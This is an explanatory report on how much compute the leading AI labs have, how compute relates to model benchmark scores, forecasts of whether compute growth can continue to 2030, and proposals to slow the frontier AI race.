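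The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a less reliable source, an OpenAI memo to investors. OpenAI had an obvious incentive to understate its rival's capacity. But Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million is plausible. The memo's figure fits less well with Anthropic's cloud spending, which was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, although the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips may explain part of the gap, or Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

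SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites. (The documentation puts its total at 635,000 H100e, slightly more than the published table.)

Google and Meta are the hardest to estimate. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025, probably more than any other company, but Epoch AI thinks only 69% of those chips were already running. Google says about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

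5.0 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Those last two percentages could each be off by about 20 percentage points. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to the AI lab. The rest mostly run the systems that select posts and ads for people on Facebook and Instagram.

### Experiments, final runs and customers

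A lab has to split its compute between serving customers and developing new models. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between the two. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI, so about 60% went to development.

Labs spend most of their development compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. It estimates the cost of the final runs from the size of each published model. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

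If OpenAI kept to that ratio in 2025, its final runs accounted for about 5% of its compute spending. Their share of the FLOP was probably higher, because chips often sit idle between experiments. The rest of the research budget pays for test runs, model-generated training text, and models that the lab never releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that labs run so many tests because they want to know their method is right before they commit to a long and expensive run.

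A lab that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic, but it used most of the extra compute to serve ChatGPT users. If each lab divided its chips the way it divided its spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for research and training, 20% more than Anthropic's 720,000 or so. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have had around a million.

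### Do the labs with more compute have better models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale, giving more weight to the tests that best distinguish between models. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026.

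| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | Best model by the end of 2025 | Best model by September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 |
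| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.6, 156.2 |

At the end of 2025, the five labs' rankings by compute and by results were almost the same, with only Meta and SpaceXAI swapped. Only five of the 120 possible orders match the compute ranking at least this well, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck.

The match between compute and scores also depends on which dates are compared. The models on sale in December 2025 had been trained earlier, partly on the chips the labs had at the end of 2024. Against the 2024 compute ranking, 21 of the 120 possible orders of the five labs would match as well or better, so the match is weak evidence of a link. The September 2026 scores match the December 2025 compute ranking equally poorly, mainly because Anthropic had moved from third place to first.

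Most of the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so Google, SpaceXAI and Meta are nearly tied in the September ranking. Three days later, Artificial Analysis placed Meta third using different tests.

The comparison also includes only labs with a great deal of compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, slightly above the best models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may train harder for the tests, which would inflate Kimi's score. Even so, adding the Chinese labs would weaken the correlation between compute and scores. Data from five labs can show that those with the most compute tend to do well, but not how much another million chips would raise a score.

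By September, the compute ranking had probably changed too. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, about 80% of that average, up from 42% of OpenAI's spending in 2025. Some of Anthropic's money went to short-term leases, which buy less compute per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for its own use in mid-2026, excluding Colossus 1. Excluding the leases at Colossus 2 as well would leave about 590,000, slightly less than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, though SpaceX kept adding compute.

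### Meta had chips before it had results

Meta is the clearest case of a lab whose models fell short of what its compute would suggest. In July 2024, its largest Llama 3 model scored 129 on the ECI, one point behind the leader. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 and OpenAI's o3 scored 147, a gap equal to about a year of progress. Maverick did no better than V3, which DeepSeek had trained on 2,048 chips and released more than three months earlier.

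Meta hadn't run short of hardware. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. It used 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model of the family, which it never released. Part of the gap arose because Maverick did not produce a long chain of thought before answering, but GPT-4.5 didn't either, and it scored almost 138.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by rebuilding the lab. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its work on language models. The price was about twice the estimated hardware cost of Colossus in March 2025. Zuckerberg offered researchers at other labs enormous pay packages and delivered soup to some of them by hand, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). He also promised them "industry-leading levels of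 compute".

Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, scored 152.6 in April 2026, nearly 20 points above Maverick a year earlier. The frontier rose by about 14 points over the same period. Two updates that summer added almost three points to Meta's score. Muse Spark 1.1 cost only $0.26 per task on one set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a difficult test of tax work, the newer Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6.0% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test is narrow, but Meta's models are now close enough to the leaders' to be compared with them.

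The lab's compute quadrupled during 2025, so the new researchers may not deserve all the credit. Meta then added more compute at Prometheus, its large site in Ohio. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus grew from 92,000 H100e in October 2025 to 760,000 in late May 2026, when it was briefly the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI projected that it would reach about a million by October. Hyperion, in Louisiana, had no working chips in April 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, more than twice what any of the five labs used in December 2025.

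### Google's TPUs and scattered campuses

Google gets more compute for its money than its rivals because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Three-quarters of the computing power it owned at the end of 2025 came from TPUs. A TPU passes numbers through a large grid of multipliers, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. The latest version, TPUv7, has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

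SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, which has a similar speed. Google also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's compute may cost less than $1 per H100e-hour, half the usual market rent. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, totaling two million H100e. That is more than DeepMind's entire estimated compute nine months earlier, though outside customers such as Anthropic also use TPUs.

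Google has also relied less than its rivals on one enormous site. Epoch AI's data for May 2026 include 13 working Google campuses totaling about 1.6 million H100e. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000, less than half as much as Prometheus. Four of the campuses are within about 60 miles of Omaha, Nebraska, and together had around 440,000.

Smaller campuses make it easier to find electricity, but a large training run then has to span several of them. Google has trained models this way since at least 2023, when it described using several data centers for the largest of its first Gemini models. The method extends the one inside a single cluster, where copies of the model combine their gradients after every step. Each copy stays on one campus because the chips that share it exchange data constantly. After a step, each campus adds up the gradients from its chips, and the campuses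 then exchange only these totals over optical fiber.

For a model with a trillion parameters, each total takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, however many chips contributed to it. If two campuses exchanged their totals in a quarter of a second, the 2.4-second step estimated earlier for Colossus would lengthen by about a tenth, and the link would have to carry 64 terabits per second in each direction. The network connections of 160 Colossus GPUs can send data at that rate, and a few pairs of modern optical fibres can carry it. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

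The main drawback of synchronizing campuses at every training step is that they all have to wait for the slowest one, and a broken link can stop the whole run. DeepMind researchers have tested a looser method, DiLoCo, in which each campus trains alone for hundreds of steps before the campuses combine their changes. This cuts the traffic between campuses several hundredfold, but their copies of the model diverge in the meantime.

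Cheap chips have not kept Google in the lead. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score when it came out in November 2025, but OpenAI passed it three weeks later. By September 2026, Google was more than five points behind Anthropic, or four to five months of progress at the usual pace. It has since released Gemini 4. Google is also building larger sites, including one in Goodnight, Texas, that Epoch AI expects to reach two million H100e in October 2027.

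### Separating compute from skill

Comparing many models gives a better test than comparing five labs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions, and estimated its training compute from its parameters and tokens. They then fitted this formula:

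**log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder**

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to 100% minus the score. By this formula, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread to every lab. The developer effect, which the researchers call "secret sauce", is what a company gets from the same compute beyond those shared methods. The remainder is particular to each model.

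Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explained about 14%. Nearly half was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%. Methods shared by the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last thirds of the period.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's, despite the lab's reputation for efficiency, used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft mostly released small models and trained several of them on text written by stronger models, so its apparent efficiency may partly reflect OpenAI's compute. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently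 as one at the 10th.

At the frontier, however, compute mattered most. The researchers found that it accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

Those percentages are probably too high, because the study puts growth in the top models' compute at almost 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so growth that large would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27, more than four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The range given earlier for GPT-4.5, 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26, implies growth of only 130- to 580-fold. With the study's slope, that growth adds 1.7 to 2.2 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared methods. Compute would still be the largest influence, but by a factor of two or three instead of four.

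The study also leaves out most reinforcement learning compute, so it would count any gain from that compute as skill. Its data end in March 2025, before reinforcement learning took a large share of the budget, so the percentages may not hold for 2026 models.

### Good models bring in money for compute

Comparing labs is also difficult because a good model helps pay for the next cluster. Suppose two labs start with the same number of chips, but one has better engineers. Its model wins more customers, and a year later the lab can afford twice as many chips. An outsider comparing the labs then would see that the one with more compute has the better model, even though its lead began with better engineers.

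Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for its coding models, and in May it leased Colossus 1. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI also traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centers. Lenders arranged much of it before that revenue arrived, betting on models that Anthropic had yet to build.

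Mertens and colleagues remove part of this problem by estimating a separate effect for each developer, but they hold that effect constant for the whole period. If a developer's engineers improve while its budget grows, the estimated effect of compute can include some of the gains from the engineers' work.

xAI, Meta and Google offer a cleaner test of the effect of compute because they did not pay for it with revenue from good language models. Their results varied widely. xAI bought its first 100,000 GPUs with investors' money, before Grok had earned much, and quickly reached the frontier. Meta paid for its chips with advertising revenue, but Llama 4 was disappointing. Google also had advertising profits and the cheapest chips, but it has led only at times.

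Scaling experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide how much compute each model gets. The Chinchilla experiments and earlier scaling-law experiments leave little doubt that a lab that keeps its method fixed gets a better model by using more compute. But they can't show how much of Anthropic's lead over Meta comes from compute, since the two labs use different methods and data.

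## Forecasts of how long compute can keep growing

The five largest labs together had about 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later, slightly more than four times as many. Two detailed forecasts of whether such growth could last until 2030 are now old enough to check. One extends the trends in the largest machines, and the other is based on the physical limits to the growth of training runs.

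### The largest machine

Pilz and colleagues found that each year between 2019 and 2025, the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold, their electricity needs doubled and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Starting from Colossus 1 in March 2025, they projected that if these trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Its hardware would cost $200 billion and its buildings about another $90 billion.

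Late November 2026 was 1.7 years after the starting point. For computing power, the trend then gives 200,000 × 2.5^1.7, or about 950,000 H100e. Colossus 2 was ahead on every measure:

| | Trend for late November 2026 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.95 million H100e | 1.48 million H100e |
| AI chips | 440,000 | About 580,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 1.0 GW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Hardware cost | $21 billion | About $26 billion |

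(Colossus 2 has 1.25 gigawatts of IT power, but the trend includes cooling. The hardware cost assumes that computing equipment accounts for 55% of the site's estimated $47 billion.)

The trend predicted that the leading machine would reach 1.48 million H100e in May 2027, about six months too late. Pilz and colleagues had noted that company-owned systems were growing faster, at 2.7-fold a year. That rate gives 1.08 million, closer but still too low.

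The result also depends on what counts as one machine. SpaceX rents out much of Colossus 2, and in mid-2026 it had only about 590,000 H100e there for its own use, compared with the 500,000 forecast for June.

Planned sites would keep the record ahead of the trend for at least another year. Epoch AI projects 3.5 million H100e at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion two months later, when the trend would put the record at 2.6 million. Doubling every year from there would reach the 20 million H100e projected for June 2030. The power target is harder to meet, since OpenAI's Ohio campus is designed for 10 gigawatts but is not due to reach that until 2032.

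### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, started from the largest training runs, whose compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer would train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
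|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the machine | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It concluded that the run would probably be possible and that power would be the first limit to bind, followed by chips.

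So far, training compute has roughly kept to the trend. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2024. Fourfold annual growth from there gives about 7.5 × 10^26 in September 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10^26. But most of the increase came in the first year. Grok 4 reached about 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, and the record less than doubled in the next 14 months. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, the largest run now has to grow about 3.5-fold a year.

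### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Meta's, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the work done per watt, and training for three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. With these savings, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

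Epoch AI's central estimate is that the best-supplied company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one training run in 2030, which now looks low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts in 2027 and gave half to a single run, it would have the 6 gigawatts needed three years early, although 2027 chips would do less computation with that power than 2030 chips.

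Developers gained this time by building their own power supplies instead of waiting for the grid. In 2024, new US power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically took ten years to complete, while a company could build a gas plant in under two. Epoch AI still doubted that any planned power station could supply more than 3 gigawatts to a data center next to it by 2030. Since then, developers have planned dedicated gas plants for at least three Stargate sites, and xAI started Colossus 2 on mobile turbines, despite a long dispute over permits.

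Private power is expensive. The plant for the Ohio campus works out to about $3,300 per kilowatt, while Epoch AI had assumed about $900 for a gas plant without carbon capture. But power costs about a quarter as much as the computing equipment it supplies. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford the generators, so permits and turbine deliveries are more likely than price to cause delays.

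### Chips and memory

The 2030 training run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips. If one lab could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The main limits on production were the fast memory attached to each chip and the packaging step that joins the two.

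The AI chips sold worldwide may pass 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the autumn of 2027, up from about 20 million at the end of 2025. This assumes that the total grows about 2.5-fold a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the amount added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow to match.

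Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The memory shortage is a more worrying sign. Manufacturers increased output of fast memory partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which then became scarce. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here* that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects shortages to worsen through 2027 and ease in 2028, when new factories open. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, plans to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and its customers are still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

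### Training data

By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, more than 30 times the largest known training sets of 2024. That would be enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Estimates of the web's size vary widely, and Epoch AI's high figure, from Villalobos and colleagues (2024), is 2,000 trillion tokens. Much of this text is of little use. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, excludes about 85% of the material gathered for it.

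Text is not an immediate limit, however. If OpenAI followed the Chinchilla rule and spent all of GPT-6 Astra's compute on pretraining, it needed about 56 trillion tokens. By the same rule, a lab that quadruples its compute every year needs twice as much text each year, so it would need 500 trillion tokens in late 2029.

Images and video could postpone the shortage. Epoch AI estimated that those on the internet are equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens of text, if a model can represent each image or second of video with 22 tokens. But it found little research on whether training on images and video makes a model better at language.

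Labs can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Epoch AI calculated that this might double the compute needed for a training run, because generating good text could take as much compute as training on it. Like reinforcement learning, the method works best when a program can check the result. If the checks are weak, a model trained on other models' mistakes may stop improving or get worse. Epoch AI therefore left synthetic data out of its forecast.

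Labs have since moved toward training on data that models generate. Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, uses the model's own attempts rather than more web pages. SpaceXAI also used an AI-generated dataset for Grok 4.6.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining has not stalled. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of pretraining loss over time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that the graph shows "remarkable acceleration" over about a year. If labs were running out of useful text, their losses should be falling more slowly.

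### Delays inside the machine

Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely. A model's layers have to run in order, and each batch of text has to finish before the next one starts. Epoch AI estimated a minimum of about 120 microseconds per layer for each batch on existing hardware. A model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.12 seconds per batch, so at most about 200 million batches would fit into nine months. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them.

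Epoch AI first estimated that this limit was far above 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Its separate analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, found that moving data between and within chips begins to limit training at 2 × 10^28 FLOP and makes it impossible beyond 2 × 10^31. The lower figure is only 21 times the estimate for Astra, and a lab whose compute grew fourfold a year would reach it in late 2028. Labs could train beyond that point, especially if they found a way to use much larger batches, but each chip would do less useful arithmetic.

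### Money

Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100e, including buildings and power. At that price, 20 million H100e would cost $640 billion. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the whole site, including buildings and power, improved at that rate, the total would fall to about $220 billion by late 2030.

Epoch AI estimated that capital expenditure on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to fund further growth with savings, loans and new shares.

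Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because its investors are also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

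The Information reached the opposite conclusion, calling capital "the primary bottleneck" when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both can be right, because Anthropic has suppliers that will guarantee its debts, while a smaller cloud company may have to borrow on its own credit. Anthropic's loans also date from a period of extraordinary revenue growth. If sceptics are right that there is a bubble, money could become the first thing to limit compute growth.

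### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The labs' compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because the labs have taken a larger share of that supply. The five largest used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If chips begin operating about three months after their sale, as Epoch AI assumes, the labs had 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation, or 38%. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and AI for images, biology or robots.

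If the labs' compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's grows more slowly, their share has to rise. The time until they use everything is:

**years = log(1 / current share) / log(labs' growth / world growth)**

| Growth in world compute | Years from the end of 2025 | Labs would use all of it by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 5.0 | End of 2030 |
| 3-fold a year | 3.4 | Spring 2029 |
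| 2.5-fold a year | 2.1 | Early 2028 |

If chip production were still growing at the older rate of 3.3-fold, the labs could keep up their pace until the end of the decade. At the current, slower rate, they have until early 2028, and in practice less, because Meta will keep using some of its chips to choose ads. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year, and thought competition for chips from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

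After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to triple its spending every year, even with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, over a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI itself dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects the labs' compute to keep growing, but more slowly.

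### What slower growth would do to AI progress

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. Matching the progress from the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. The post also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining. If so, it could not make up for the slowdown.

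The post's estimate is about compute alone and leaves out algorithmic progress, which Ho and colleagues put at 2.7-fold a year. This makes a large difference to how long a lab needs for a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which is about the size of the step between early GPT generations:

| Growth in training compute | If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year | If efficiency stops improving |
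|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 3.3 years | 11.4 years |

The bottom row roughly matches the slowdown in the forum post. Each step takes less than twice as long as it does now if efficiency keeps improving, and about six times as long if those improvements stop.

The truth probably lies between the two columns, because better methods partly depend on compute. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions show their full benefit only in large training runs. But AI models now do some of this research, which could speed it up. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold, progress would probably slow noticeably but not stop.

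### Votes against data centers

Voters can stop a data center even when its developer has the money, chips and power to build it. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also mentions anger over pollution.

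These votes don't reliably reflect national opinion, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. A developer can also move to another town. But few places have enough land and power for a gigawatt site, and the results make one harder to find.

State governments could do more to slow construction. In Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene site, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to soon cost $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. At the state's 6.25% rate, the tax on $20 billion of computing equipment would be $1.25 billion, or about 3% of the cost of a $38 billion site. A developer could absorb that, but a moratorium could cost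 a gigawatt site around $10 billion in revenue for every year of delay.

### Proposals to slow the race

Some heads of AI companies now want to slow down too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

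On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

The delay will probably make little difference. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because only one lab is waiting, and its researchers can continue with smaller experiments, which together normally use far more compute than final training runs.

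In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that labs move compute from improving models to serving customers and doing safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their illustration of a less strict limit, the share of a lab's compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Such a rule could therefore slow AI research without reducing demand for chips, and a lab short of compute for its customers might earn more.

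Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to train models below a common limit on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but prefer other limits, because a lab could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. Pachocki also acknowledged that the limit would miss advances outside pretraining.

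The main dispute is over how much time the world needs to make AI safe. Amodei thinks labs can build AI safely and rejects a complete pause. He argues that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states might get ahead, and that the world would lose benefits such as cures for most major diseases. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

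Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American labs would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible if distillation explains much of China's recent progress, but if Chinese labs rely mainly on their own research, a long American pause would let them catch up. The American lead is roughly three to ten months, depending on the measure, so American labs could delay by six weeks without losing it, but a delay of several years would need China's agreement.
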